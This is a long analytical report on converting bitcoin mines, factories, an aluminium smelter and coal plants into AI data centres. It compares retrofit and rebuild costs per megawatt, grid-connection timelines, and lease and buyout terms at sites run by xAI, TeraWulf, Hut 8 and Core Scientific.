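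The Vertiv contract alone comes to $7.2 million per megawatt. That probably understates the cost per megawatt of computing, because the 18 MW appears to be utility capacity. Keel expects a PUE of 1.15 to 1.35 across the sites it is developing. A PUE in that range would leave Moses Lake with 13 to 16 MW for computers, and the Vertiv contract would cost $8.2 million to $9.7 million per megawatt of computing. The contract excludes backup power and presumably much of the construction work, for which state records name another firm, Turner Construction.

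Keel said in November 2026 that the new data centre was under construction, according to Benzinga's *Keel Infrastructure Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The data centre will enter service in 2027 at the earliest, and the state record lists 3 December 2027 as the end of the project. If the work takes that long, the site will have gone 19 months without mining income. Keel started building before it had announced a tenant, so it may have to alter the design to suit the one that signs.

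### The cost per megawatt

Bajarin estimates that a simple air-cooled mine costs a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt, somewhat less than CoinShares estimates. He puts liquid-cooled AI halls at $6 million to $8 million per megawatt, or $10 million to $13 million with full redundancy. He describes the gap as roughly tenfold, but his figures imply that it is closer to twentyfold.

Estimates per megawatt for particular projects fall in or near that range. *Bitcoin Mining's AI Pivot* (2026), from the investor newsletter insights4vc, gives $8 million to $10 million for CB-5, a 160 MW building at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's mining site in western New York. Loadline's *Derate #001* (2026) cites Cipher's own estimate of $9 million to $11 million for new halls at its Barber Lake site in Texas. On IREN's November 2025 call, an analyst put the cost of the company's new Texas halls at $14 million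 to $16 million, and Draper attributed part of this to the network for 100 MW clusters.

| Work | Cost per megawatt | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Air-cooled bitcoin mine | A few hundred thousand dollars | November 2025 | Bajarin |
| Redundancy added to IREN's mining halls | About $2 million | November 2025 | 業績會第一現場 |
| Riot's retrofit for AMD, 25 MW | $3.6 million | January 2026 | TheEnergyMag |
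| Keel's Vertiv contract, 18 MW | $7.2 million | 2025 filing | Data Center Frontier |
| TeraWulf's CB-5 building, 160 MW | $8–10 million | February 2026 | insights4vc |
| Cipher's Barber Lake, 168 MW | $9–11 million | June 2026 | Loadline |
| IREN's new Texas halls, 200 MW | $14–16 million | November 2025 | 業績會第一現場 |

The spread comes partly from how companies count megawatts. Cipher's estimate is per megawatt of IT capacity, of which the site will have 168 MW, supported by up to 244 MW from the grid. Dividing the same cost by the grid figure would give about $6.2 million to $7.6 million per megawatt, which makes the project look about a third cheaper.

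The cost of Riot's first phase, $3.6 million per megawatt, may also be a poor guide to the cost of the rest of Rockdale. Loadline argues that the first phase is the cheap one because it uses what is already there, and that the figure shouldn't be applied to later phases without knowing their density, cooling and redundancy. This seems right, though Loadline gives no cost for a later phase to prove it. Riot's plans for Corsicana, its other Texas campus, support this argument. Riot has redesigned its standard building there to hold 168 MW of IT capacity instead of 112 MW, at more than 1,000 watts per square foot, according to TheEnergyMag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW, Cuts Coinbase Loan Rate* (2026). An old mining shed is unlikely to support a density close to that.

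### When a retrofit is enough

A retrofit makes most sense for a tenant that wants air-cooled chips soon and in fairly small clusters. Draper said IREN's Canadian halls suit customers looking for 500 to 4,000 GPUs. These customers include AI start-ups and larger companies that use the chips for inference. The building has to be strong enough to hold the new racks, and the tenant has to accept whatever redundancy the owner can add at a reasonable cost.

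New halls become the better choice once the tenant wants liquid-cooled racks. Bajarin writes that fitting liquid cooling into a mining building often approaches the cost and complexity of building from scratch. For nearly the same money, a new hall also gives the owner a stronger floor, a better layout and room for denser racks later. Riot's building for AMD shows that high-density work in an old building is possible at 25 MW, but not that the same approach would work at 200 MW.

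The tenant's procedures can also rule out a retrofit. The largest cloud companies build from standard designs, and several of their teams have to approve any departure from them. Bajarin thinks this can be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Newer AI cloud companies are more willing to adapt to an unusual building, so miners are more likely to find tenants for a retrofit among them.

### Can miners build complex data centres?

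Smolaks called it "peculiar" that so many miners were turning to much more complex buildings at the same time. Few had run a traditional data centre before 2020, yet they were now trying to install dense racks and liquid cooling across tens of megawatts, often doing things nobody had tried before. He also expected their orders to lengthen the wait for transformers, generators and other large equipment.

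Smolaks's employer sells certification of data-centre designs and operations, so it has an interest in developers taking its standards seriously. Still, he noted that the miners were hiring engineers and builders with experience of very large cloud data centres, and that the results met industry standards. Their access to power and tolerance for risk also let them move faster than much of the competition. His doubt about whether today's buildings can support 500 kW racks applies equally to established developers.

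IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, argued the miners' side on the November 2025 call. He said that Microsoft had accepted a data centre IREN designed itself, from the substation to the arrangement of the GPUs, and claimed that IREN had "never, ever missed a construction or commissioning date" since it became a listed company. Microsoft's approval is a good sign, but it came before IREN had delivered the halls, and the contract includes penalties for late delivery.

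Some of the results since then support him. IREN finished its work at Prince George, and Riot completed the first 25 MW for AMD on time and on budget in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*. By then AMD had doubled its lease to 50 MW, which suggests it was satisfied with the early work. But these were retrofits, and Smolaks was mainly concerned with much larger and denser projects.

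CoinShares' count for the second quarter of 2026 is better evidence that miners can build and run some large AI halls. Hosts were billing for about 550 MW, far more than retrofits the size of Riot's could account for. But insights4vc reports that Core Scientific has been "struggling to be on time" with construction. Riot faces a larger test of its own at Rockdale, where it is due to deliver the first 96 MW of a 191 MW project in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

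### What happens to each component

The table gives the usual outcome for each part of a mine, although individual sites differ. The retrofit column applies to air-cooled chips and the rebuild column to liquid-cooled ones.

| Component | Retrofit | Rebuild on site |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Kept | Kept |
| Substation and large transformers | Kept, sometimes with a spare transformer added | Kept, usually with more transformers for redundancy |
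| Power distribution inside the site | Partly kept, with new units to feed the racks | Scrapped and replaced at higher voltage |
| Batteries and generators | Added if the tenant wants them | Added |
| Cooling | Air cooling kept and adapted | Scrapped and replaced with liquid cooling |
| Floors and structure | Kept, with reinforcement where necessary | New halls, often after demolition of the old ones |
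| Fibre to the site | Kept if adequate, otherwise extended | Extended, with a second route |
| Network between chips | New | New, and larger |
| Physical security | Upgraded | New |
| Mining machines and their racks | Removed | Removed |

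## Converting factories, smelters and power plants

A bitcoin mine gives an AI developer a large power connection but few usable buildings. Closed industrial sites vary more. A factory may have an excellent building but hardly any electricity. Smelters can have power connections of hundreds of megawatts, though their buildings may not be worth keeping.

### What each kind of site offers

A factory usually has a large weatherproof shell, a strong floor and roads that can take heavy lorries. Its power connection is often small, because assembly lines need little electricity for their size. *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a 1972 factory that later became a bitcoin mine and has 30 MW of power for 617,000 square feet.

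An aluminium smelter passes a very large current through molten material day and night, so it has heavy substations and a power supply of hundreds of megawatts. Its long halls are poorly suited to computers because they let heat and fumes escape.

A closed power plant has a transmission connection, land and usually a water supply. The connection was built to send power out, and the same lines can bring power in, but the utility first has to check that the rest of the grid can deliver enough power to the site. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner was a 685 MW coal plant before it became a cryptocurrency mine and then an AI campus.

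### The Electrolux factory in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, which it switched on in July 2024. The factory was fairly modern. A $97 million state grant from 2010 helped pay for it, according to an update of 5 May 2025 from MLGW (2025), the city's electricity, gas and water utility.

The existing building spared xAI much of the work of constructing a new data centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, builders usually clear the site, lay foundations and put up the steel, roof and cladding before they install most of the cooling and electrical equipment. xAI could start near the end of that sequence. The study also tracks a new 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer broke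 ground in October 2024 and was well advanced on the roof 13 months later. At that pace, starting with a sound shell saves about a year.

The factory came with much less electricity. According to Tom's Hardware, the existing substation could supply only 8 MW when Colossus opened, and MLGW raised this to 50 MW over the summer. Tom's Hardware also cites an expert estimate that xAI's first 100,000 GPUs needed about 155 MW. The table applies that ratio to the grid power available at each date. The May 2025 figure comes from the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

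| Date | Grid power | GPUs it could run | Source for the power |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| July 2024 | 8 MW | About 5,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late summer 2024 | 50 MW | About 32,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 1 May 2025 | 150 MW | About 97,000 | Greater Memphis Chamber |
| December 2025, projected | 300 MW | About 194,000 | MLGW |

The increase to 150 MW depended on a new substation, which xAI paid for. MLGW attributes 142 MW of this to the new substation and 8 MW to the old one, so the previous summer's 50 MW was probably a stopgap. About 95% of the first phase's grid power therefore came through equipment that the factory did not have.

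The site's industrial history didn't exempt xAI from grid studies either. MLGW and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies it, require a study for any new load of 5 MW or more, and they studied each of xAI's 150 MW requests separately. The second request required another substation, again at xAI's expense, and the approval of TVA's board. xAI also agreed to cut its grid consumption when demand is high, and it installed 150 MW of batteries that can help it do so without stopping the computers.

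### Gas turbines and permits

xAI made up the shortfall with gas turbines. It could do this quickly because a 16-inch gas main already served the factory, and it paid for a larger branch from it. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the site was still not fully online and was running on temporary generators while it waited for the substation.

The turbines became the most disputed part of the project. Aerial photographs showed 35 of them by April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI's permits allowed 15, but the company may not have had permits for even those, since MLGW wrote in May that xAI's application to the county health department was still pending. The county approved 15 permanent turbines in July.

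### Did xAI build Colossus in 122 days?

Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* repeats the best-known claim about the project, that xAI built the facility in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 19 days, presumably for installing the computers alone, compared with the four years that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers usual.

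MLGW's updates give no date for xAI's purchase of the factory or for the start of work, so they don't show when the 122 days began. The Greater Memphis Chamber puts the project's announcement less than a year before 1 May 2025. Counted from the earliest possible announcement date, the 122 days would end in September 2024, after the cluster had opened in July. Either xAI began work before the announcement, or its count includes weeks when part of the cluster was already running.

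In either case, the grid could then supply at most a third of the power the first 100,000 GPUs needed. The 122 days are believable as the time to fit out an existing building and start running it largely on temporary power. The grid was supplying the whole first phase just under a year after the announcement. That is still faster than the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists gives as the usual time from concept to commissioning.

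The building would have saved less time without the turbines, because most of the chips would have sat idle until the substation opened in May 2025. A developer who buys an empty factory, as xAI did, but has no gas supply or can't get a permit for turbines will probably have to wait for the utility to supply power.

xAI seems to have given the grid more weight when it chose its second Memphis building. That building had only a small domestic gas line, but a very large substation stood just to the west and a gas power plant just across the Mississippi border. By May 2025 xAI had discussed taking between 260 MW and 1.1 GW there.

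### The Hawesville smelter

Century Aluminum ran a smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, from 1969 until 2022, when it closed the smelter because of high energy prices. The smelter drew 482 MW continuously. On 2 February 2026 TeraWulf (2026) announced that it had bought the site, with more than 250 buildable acres and a substation that was still energised. Talks about restarting the smelter had continued until a few months before the sale, according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026).

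TeraWulf is keeping the smelter's grid connection and clearing the rest of the site. The energy plan it filed with the state in August (TeraWulf, 2026) includes its supply contract with two local cooperatives, Big Rivers and Kenergy. The contract lets the data centre draw up to 482 MW, the same amount the smelter used, through the same five 161-kilovolt circuits.

Buying the land did not by itself secure that power. The contract takes effect only once Century transfers its transmission rights or Big Rivers obtains enough transmission service another way. It also needed approval from the state's Public Service Commission, the regional grid operator and a federal lender. The parties signed it in March, and the commission approved it in August. Those five months may not have delayed the project, because TeraWulf was demolishing the smelter in the meantime.

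At Hawesville, only the transmission lines had remained available for a large user. Big Rivers will buy electricity for the data centre on the regional market, rather than supply it from the cooperative's own power plants, and will pass on the full cost. TeraWulf therefore bears the risk of rising prices like those that closed the smelter. Once the site is complete, TeraWulf must also pay for the full 482 MW of transmission, even if it uses less. After six years it can ask to reduce that amount, but Big Rivers may then resell the capacity it gives up, and TeraWulf would need the cooperative's consent to get any of it back.

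The supply isn't completely firm, either, because Big Rivers can cut off the data centre before its rural customers in the most serious grid emergencies. Anthropic still signed its lease in July, which counts against the strictest version of Thiel's argument that AI cannot switch off. However, such emergencies are rare, and the site will have backup generators.

The connection leaves little spare power for cooling in hot weather. With 401 MW of IT capacity under lease, the site's PUE must stay at or below 1.20 at full load to keep within the 482 MW limit. In June, TeraWulf had told the commission to expect about 370 MW of computing, which would have allowed a PUE of 1.30. A completed 401 MW campus would be somewhat smaller than the fifth-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI now lists, which has 473 MW.

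### How much time the smelter saves

TeraWulf expects the first capacity at Hawesville in the second half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Why TeraWulf and Anthropic are driving the shift from crypto mining*. The first capacity would arrive 17 to 23 months after the purchase. Its other Kentucky project, Muskie, is a useful comparison because the utility has to build the connection. *KY Power will build new infrastructure to support TeraWulf data center project* (Tate, 2026) reports that in October the utility was still showing residents its plans for two transmission lines and a substation. TeraWulf bought Muskie in May 2026 and expects its first 500 MW phase to start drawing power in 2028, according to its October release (TeraWulf, 2026). That would be 19 to 31 months after the purchase.

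At the midpoint of each range, converting the smelter saves about five months. The ranges are one company's targets for two unfinished projects, and Muskie's grid planning may have begun before TeraWulf bought it. But the small difference makes sense, because TeraWulf still has to demolish the smelter at Hawesville and build 401 MW of new halls. The smelter's existing grid connection would save much more time if Muskie's new lines ran late.

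Using the smelter site doesn't seem to make the data halls cheaper. TeraWulf assumes they will cost $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing, in line with its costs at Lake Mariner and at Abernathy, Texas.

### Homer City and Morgantown

The coal plant at Homer City, once the largest in Pennsylvania, closed in June 2023, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 its owners announced that they would replace it with a data-centre campus and a gas plant of up to 4.5 GW, more than twice the old plant's 2 GW. Data Center Dynamics reported that they expected to begin operating in 2027.

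The owners of the Homer City coal plant demolished it in March 2025. A year later, workers were about to put up the first vertical steel for the gas plant replacing it, according to Axios' *Homer City plant will boost local power supply* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Gas-Fired Plant Hits 1,000 Workers on Construction Site* gives 2028 as the target for the gas plant, a year later than originally planned and about five years after the coal plant closed.

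Homer City keeps its grid connections and access to water, according to Hart Energy. Fortune called the connections "invaluable". They let the owners sell surplus power and could provide a backup supply. But the campus is designed to run on its own gas plant, so its opening depends on finishing seven large turbines and the buildings around them. The connections would bring the opening forward only if the utility agreed to supply some of the data centres before the gas plant was ready.

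TeraWulf faces a similar problem at Morgantown, a Maryland power station whose purchase it announced on the same day as Hawesville's. Morgantown is still running and can generate about 210 MW. TeraWulf wants the site to support up to 1 GW of computing while still supplying more power to the grid than it takes, so it has to add generation and batteries first. Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported that the sale also needed federal approval and consents from third parties. In October, TeraWulf still described Maryland as one of the places where it was "developing and pursuing" campuses.

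### Contamination, permits and jobs

Heavy industry often contaminates the ground, and the buyer has to deal with this before laying foundations. At Hawesville, TeraWulf has joined a programme for brownfields (land that may be contaminated) and is monitoring the air while it demolishes the smelter. Demolition and clean-up were still under way in August 2026, six months after the purchase. At Homer City, a year passed between the demolition and the new steelwork. xAI avoided this stage in Memphis by keeping the existing building.

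Industrial zoning helps, but it doesn't remove the need for new permits. The Hawesville site has drawn pushback, as Skibell (2026) notes in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*. But it was already zoned for heavy industry, and Mike Baker, head of the county's industrial foundation, doubted that opponents could block the sale. TeraWulf still needed permits for stormwater and for building on the Ohio River floodplain, and it has yet to apply for an air permit for its generators. In August, Kentucky's governor added a requirement to show that data centres would not raise other customers' bills.

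The smelter employed more than 600 people. TeraWulf expects about 95 permanent jobs and thinks Anthropic might need up to as many again, so the site would replace less than a third of the jobs the county lost. Baker preferred that to an idle smelter, and the county's chief executive wrote to the state in support of the project. The comparison would have looked worse while a restart was still possible, because the data centre takes all the power the smelter would have needed.

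### Which assets shorten the schedule

| | Memphis | Hawesville | Homer City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former use | Appliance factory | Aluminium smelter | Coal power plant |
| Existing connection | 8 MW | 482 MW | About 2 GW, for sending power out |
| Planned supply | 300 MW from the grid | 482 MW from the grid | Up to 4.5 GW generated on site |
| Old buildings | Kept | Being demolished | Demolished |
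| Project announced | 2024 | February 2026 | April 2025 |
| First operation | July 2024 | Second half of 2027, planned | 2028, planned |

A live grid connection that can already draw hundreds of megawatts is the most dependable of these assets, provided the seller can transfer the rights to use it. With one, a developer avoids the risk of waiting years for a utility, even if the halls then take two years to build. A sound building can save more time, as it did for xAI in Memphis, but only if the developer can find power for it. Because xAI needed that power, the gas main was almost as important as the factory.

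A coal plant's grid connection is worth less than its size suggests if the developer has to build a new power station before it can run the computers. A site's existing water rights may also add little value. The Hawesville smelter used 550,000 gallons of water a day, but TeraWulf plans a closed cooling system that won't draw on the river. The smelter's buildings only added demolition work.

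## Leasing the site, removing the miners and the time saved

An AI data centre can open only once it has permits, power, electrical equipment, finished halls and working chips. A developer can work on most of these at the same time, so the opening date depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. A conversion saves time only if it shortens that chain.

### How long each step takes

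Developers secure land first because a utility normally wants to know that an applicant controls the site. Permit times vary too much between counties for a national average to be useful, and a local moratorium can stop a project. An owner converting a site already has the land but often needs new permits, such as those for backup generators.

The grid connection usually takes longest. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) assume that it takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. They had to estimate this from how long power plants waited between 2018 and 2023. A data centre's wait could be shorter or longer, and the queue figure that CoinShares cites has the same weakness. TeraWulf expects a fairly short wait at its Muskie site.

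A developer can avoid the wait by generating its own power, but this is also slow. Newkirk and colleagues allow 24 months for solar panels with batteries and 40 to 42 months for a gas plant. They assume a gas turbine takes 36 months to arrive, the fastest time a manufacturer has reported, but quoted waits range from four to seven years.

Bajarin warns that large transformers and switchgear can also take years to arrive. A developer who orders them early can wait for them and the grid connection at the same time, but the risk is that the utility might later refuse the connection or offer less power.

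Building the halls takes one to two years. Installing the chips can be much quicker. xAI reportedly took 19 days to install its first cluster in Memphis, though few tenants are likely to match that. A hall may also not earn rent as soon as it is energised. In March 2026 Core Scientific had energised about 350 MW but was billing for nearly 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its billing had reached 395 MW by the end of June, so some halls may have been energised for up to four months before they earned rent.

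| Step | Usual duration at a new site | Rebuild on site | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and buying land | Months | Skipped | Skipped |
| Permits | Months, sometimes much longer | Mostly unchanged | Shortened |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | Skipped | Skipped |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years | Skipped, unless the tenant wants a spare | Skipped, unless the tenant wants a spare |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 1–2 years | Unchanged | Skipped if the old equipment is suitable |
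| Removing miners | None | Added, 1–2 months | Added, 1–2 months |
| Construction | 1–2 years | Unchanged | Shortened to weeks or months |
| Chip installation | Weeks to months | Unchanged | Unchanged |

At a new site, the developer can obtain permits and build the halls while the utility studies and builds the grid connection. If the connection takes three years, building the halls faster doesn't let the site open sooner. A converted site already has power, so its opening date depends on how long construction takes.

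### What the lease fixes

On 1 December 2026 Hut 8 leased a data centre to an unnamed developer of frontier AI models under an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease. The site already has about 200 MW of energised utility capacity, and Hut 8 aims to finish construction in the second quarter of 2027.

The base rent rises by 3% a year, according to Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. For the payments over the initial 18-year term to total $7.2 billion, the rent would have to start at about $308 million a year and reach about $508 million in the final year. The tenant can renew twice, for ten years each. If the 3% rises continued for all 38 years, the rent would total $21.3 billion, the total Hut 8 quotes. About two-thirds of that total therefore depends on renewals the tenant can decline.

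Hut 8 signed a triple-net lease, under which the tenant generally pays tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The company therefore expects operating income from the lease to average $400 million a year, the same as the average rent. Tenants often pay for power separately. In the first quarter of 2025 Core Scientific (2025) collected $6 million in licence fees from its AI hosting business and $2.6 million for electricity, which it passed on at cost. Under terms like these, the tenant bears the risk of higher power prices.

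The lease may also split construction costs between the host and the tenant. When CoreWeave added 70 MW at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, in February 2025, Core Scientific agreed to contribute $104 million, about $1.5 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave had to pay the rest. A host with little money can build more this way, though it will probably receive a lower rent.

Tenants need delivery dates because they have to time their chip orders to them. They often take a large site in stages. Core Scientific expects to hand over about half of a 530 MW order for AMD in 2027 and the rest during 2028, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. A late host may owe penalties, as IREN would under its contract with Microsoft. Its rent is also delayed: at Hut 8's new site, each month of delay would postpone about $26 million, before any penalty.

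### Paying the miners to leave

Before Hut 8 can fit out its 200 MW, American Bitcoin has to remove its mining machines. American Bitcoin, which was started by Hut 8, Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., runs these machines at sites that Hut 8 owns. On 27 November the two companies agreed terms for clearing four of the sites, and Hut 8 gave notice the same day for about 200 MW.

American Bitcoin must make its best efforts to leave within 30 days and must be out within 45 days unless both sides agree to an extension, according to Coin Insider's *American Bitcoin Agrees to Up to $460.7 Million Buyout With Hut 8*. The 45 days end on 11 January 2027. American Bitcoin keeps the machines and pays to move them.

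Hut 8 will pay up to $460.7 million in return, but only $25 million is unconditional. The rest depends on which sites it decides to clear.

| Site | Payment if Hut 8 clears it |
|---|---:|
| Vega, Texas | $243.4 million |
| Salt Creek, Texas | $74.8 million |
| Medicine Hat, Alberta | $67.7 million |
| Drumheller, Alberta | $49.9 million |

The notice Hut 8 has already sent comes with a payment of $243.4 million, the sum for Vega. Protos' *Hut 8 serves 'removal notice' to Trump-linked American Bitcoin* concludes that the 200 MW is very likely Vega and notes that the new AI lease covers the same amount of power. Hut 8 has not named the site for the lease, but the match is hard to explain if the site is not Vega.

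The payment comes to about $1.2 million per megawatt, or seven months of the operating income Hut 8 expects from its new tenant. Hut 8 will pay nearly all of it in monthly instalments over three years. If the building work finishes on time, most of the instalments will fall due after the rent begins. Half of each instalment, up to a yearly limit, will go towards the roughly $81 million that American Bitcoin owes Hut 8, which will slow the flow of cash to American Bitcoin.

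That price is a poor guide to what an unrelated miner would get. Hut 8 is American Bitcoin's majority shareholder, and Asher Genoot is chief executive of one company and executive chairman of the other. American Bitcoin's board had a special committee, and one of its members spoke in favour of the deal in CNA's *American Bitcoin shares jump on $460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal*. Bloomberg's *Trump family-backed American Bitcoin to receive up to $460 million* reports that Mark Palmer, a StoneX analyst who follows both companies, described the money as fair compensation for the capacity American Bitcoin is giving up. Still, a miner with no shared shareholder and a contract about to expire could probably ask for much less. A host that owns its mining machines, like IREN, has nobody to pay but loses the income from mining.

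### Can Hut 8 finish in seven months?

Hut 8's target leaves four to seven months between signing the lease and completing the work. If American Bitcoin uses all 45 days, Hut 8 will have less than six months with an empty site.

This is only plausible if much of the mine can stay. Medium-voltage switchgear alone often takes longer to arrive, so Hut 8 must either have ordered it months ago or plan to reuse what it has. Vega would be an unusually good site for this. The Block reported that, to show it can build quickly, Hut 8 cited a mining facility with racks and direct-to-chip liquid cooling that it brought online within a year of acquiring it. That description seems to fit Vega, which Hut 8 had energised by August 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *American Bitcoin Exercises Bitmain Option, Pledging 2,234 BTC for 14 EH/s* (2025).

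AI chips would still need denser racks, a new network and probably backup power. Hut 8 is also managing the design and construction of an AI data centre itself for the first time, through an affiliate, and has not published a budget. The target reflects what Hut 8 thinks is possible at an energised site, and it may be too optimistic.

### Beacon Point, where the power comes later

Beacon Point, in Nueces County, Texas, shows what Hut 8 expects to achieve at a site without an energised connection. Hut 8 planned the campus for American Bitcoin's mining machines before redirecting it to AI, according to TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026). Nobody had mined there, so it isn't a conversion. Hut 8 (2026) calls it a greenfield development, meaning one on unused land.

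When Hut 8 leased the first half of Beacon Point in May 2026, it already had an interconnection agreement for 1,000 MW, but it did not expect the first power until the first quarter of 2027. Hut 8 says that by July it was preparing the ground and had bought the equipment with the longest delivery times. The first data hall is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease*.

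| | Lease of 1 December 2026 | Beacon Point, first lease |
|---|---|---|
| Lease signed | December 2026 | May 2026 |
| Power | Already energised | Expected first quarter of 2027 |
| Due date | Work complete, second quarter of 2027 | First hall, third quarter of 2027 |
| Lease to due date | 4–7 months | 14–17 months |

The energised site would therefore open first, even though its lease was signed almost seven months later. The gap of about ten months probably understates the value of the existing power. Beacon Point's due date covers only its first hall, and its time is counted from after Hut 8 had obtained the interconnection agreement, which leaves out the years a developer might spend getting one.

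The rents also differ. Hut 8 expects its first Beacon Point lease to bring in $655 million a year and use about half of the 1,000 MW, which works out to roughly $1.3 million a year per megawatt of utility capacity. The December lease brings in $2 million per megawatt. It runs three years longer, which raises the average because the rent rises every year, but over 15 years it would still average about $1.9 million. Part of the difference could be a premium for getting power sooner. It could also reflect the tenants. Hut 8 describes the Beacon Point tenant as a high-investment-grade company, which could probably negotiate a lower rent than a young AI developer.

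### Denton's promised and delivered dates

Core Scientific's site at Denton was a bitcoin mine. By July 2026 it had 262 MW of IT capacity, with CoreWeave as the tenant and OpenAI as the likely user, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) classes the $635 million project as a renovation to turn mining buildings into data centres. However, some of the work was new construction. Contractors were pouring concrete in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI describes Core Scientific building around the existing mine, so Denton is probably better evidence about rebuilds than about retrofits.

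The table compares what Core Scientific promised with what it delivered. Two of the promises cover all its sites for CoreWeave. The June 2024 promise comes from the company's first announcement of the contracts, and the later company-wide totals come from MarketBeat and Core Scientific (2026).

| Promise | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 MW across several sites, made in June 2024 | First half of 2025 | Nearly 200 MW billing in March 2026 |
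| First 8 MW at Denton | End of May 2025 | On time |
| 250 MW across all sites, made in May 2025 | End of 2025 | About 120 MW billing at the end of 2025, 395 MW by the end of June 2026 |
| Denton conversion complete, filed in November 2024 | 29 December 2025 | Early July 2026 |

The first 8 MW came seven months after construction began, but the whole site took 20 months instead of the planned 14. Rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed work by about 60 days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Design changes also added to the delay, and Core Scientific said some of them were meant to improve GPU performance.

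The project also grew from about 190 MW to 260 MW when CoreWeave added 70 MW, three months after Core Scientific had filed the completion date. Denton had 131 MW in early March 2026 and twice that by July, so it passed the original 190 MW between two and six months late. That range is a fairer measure of the overrun than the full six months.

Chips may take time to arrive even after a hall is handed over. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), citing a report in The Information, says CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs online at Denton in January 2026. Epoch AI thinks these are Nvidia B200s, each equivalent to up to about 2.5 of the older H100s. The total would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates that the site could support 65,000 at the end of December. The delivered halls may therefore have been little more than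 60% full.

Core Scientific has since sped up. By the end of September 2026 it was billing CoreWeave for 485 MW across five campuses, four times as much as at the start of the year. It expects to deliver the last 100 MW or so by early 2027.

### Conversion does not make construction faster

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at the large American sites it tracks. The shortest figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3 between facility power and IT power, 1 GW of facility power supports about 770 MW of IT capacity. Even the slowest of these projects would have averaged 18 MW of new IT capacity a month, compared with 13 MW at Denton.

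This comparison does not show that converting a mine is slower than building on a field, because the sites in Epoch AI's list belong to some of the richest companies in the world, which can put up many halls at once, and Denton was never meant to reach 1 GW. But it also gives no sign that an existing connection speeds up the building work. Any time Denton saved came before November 2024, when a new project of the same size might still have been waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's range leaves out that wait because it starts with construction.

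### How Hyperscale Data ran short of money

All these schedules depend on the host being able to pay for the work. Hyperscale Data, a much smaller company, ended mining at its 30 MW site in Michigan to turn it into an AI data centre. It has sold all its bitcoin, about 1,113 coins, for $74 million since July 2026. It still needs $74.8 million by March to finish the infrastructure, according to CryptoPotato's *From Bitcoin to AI: A $1.2 Billion Bet That Could Backfire* (2026).

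At the end of September, Hyperscale had $17 million in unrestricted cash and $231 million in current liabilities (debts and bills due within a year). The company values the AI contract at up to $1.2 billion, but it would earn that much only if it delivered the capacity it promised and the customer extended the ten-year agreement twice.

At the yearly profit of $500,000 per megawatt that CoinShares estimates, 30 MW of mining would have earned Hyperscale $15 million a year, only a fifth of what it still needs. Core Scientific, by comparison, invested $985 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The mining profit might still have covered some of Hyperscale's debts, but the company now has neither mining income nor a finished data centre. An owner that closes its mine before it has the money to finish the new halls can leave a site with power standing idle.

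### What a month is worth

Newkirk and colleagues set out to measure how much a developer should pay to get power sooner. They multiply the hours a data centre spends waiting by the number of GPUs it would hold and by the price of renting one:

value of lost computing = hours of waiting × number of GPUs × rental price per GPU-hour

They add this to the cost of building and running each power supply, then divide the total by the electricity the supply delivers. They discount both the costs and the electricity, so later years count for less. The resulting cost per kilowatt-hour rises with every month of delay.

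If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, 100,000 of them bring in about $175 million a month, or $2.1 billion a year. A data centre of that size needs about 131 MW, so opening a year earlier is worth about $16 million per megawatt. By comparison, Hut 8's new tenant will pay an average of $2 million per megawatt a year for its site.

This probably overstates the loss. The rental price is income before the costs of electricity, staff and chips. A developer who knows the power will arrive in three years can also wait to buy its chips, and will get better ones. Newkirk and colleagues reply that the rental price is a minimum, at least for a company whose own training runs are worth more to it than renting out the chips. I give more weight to the objections, since a sensible developer wouldn't buy 100,000 GPUs before it could power them. But even a quarter of their figure would be $4 million per megawatt,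 or two years of Hut 8's rent.

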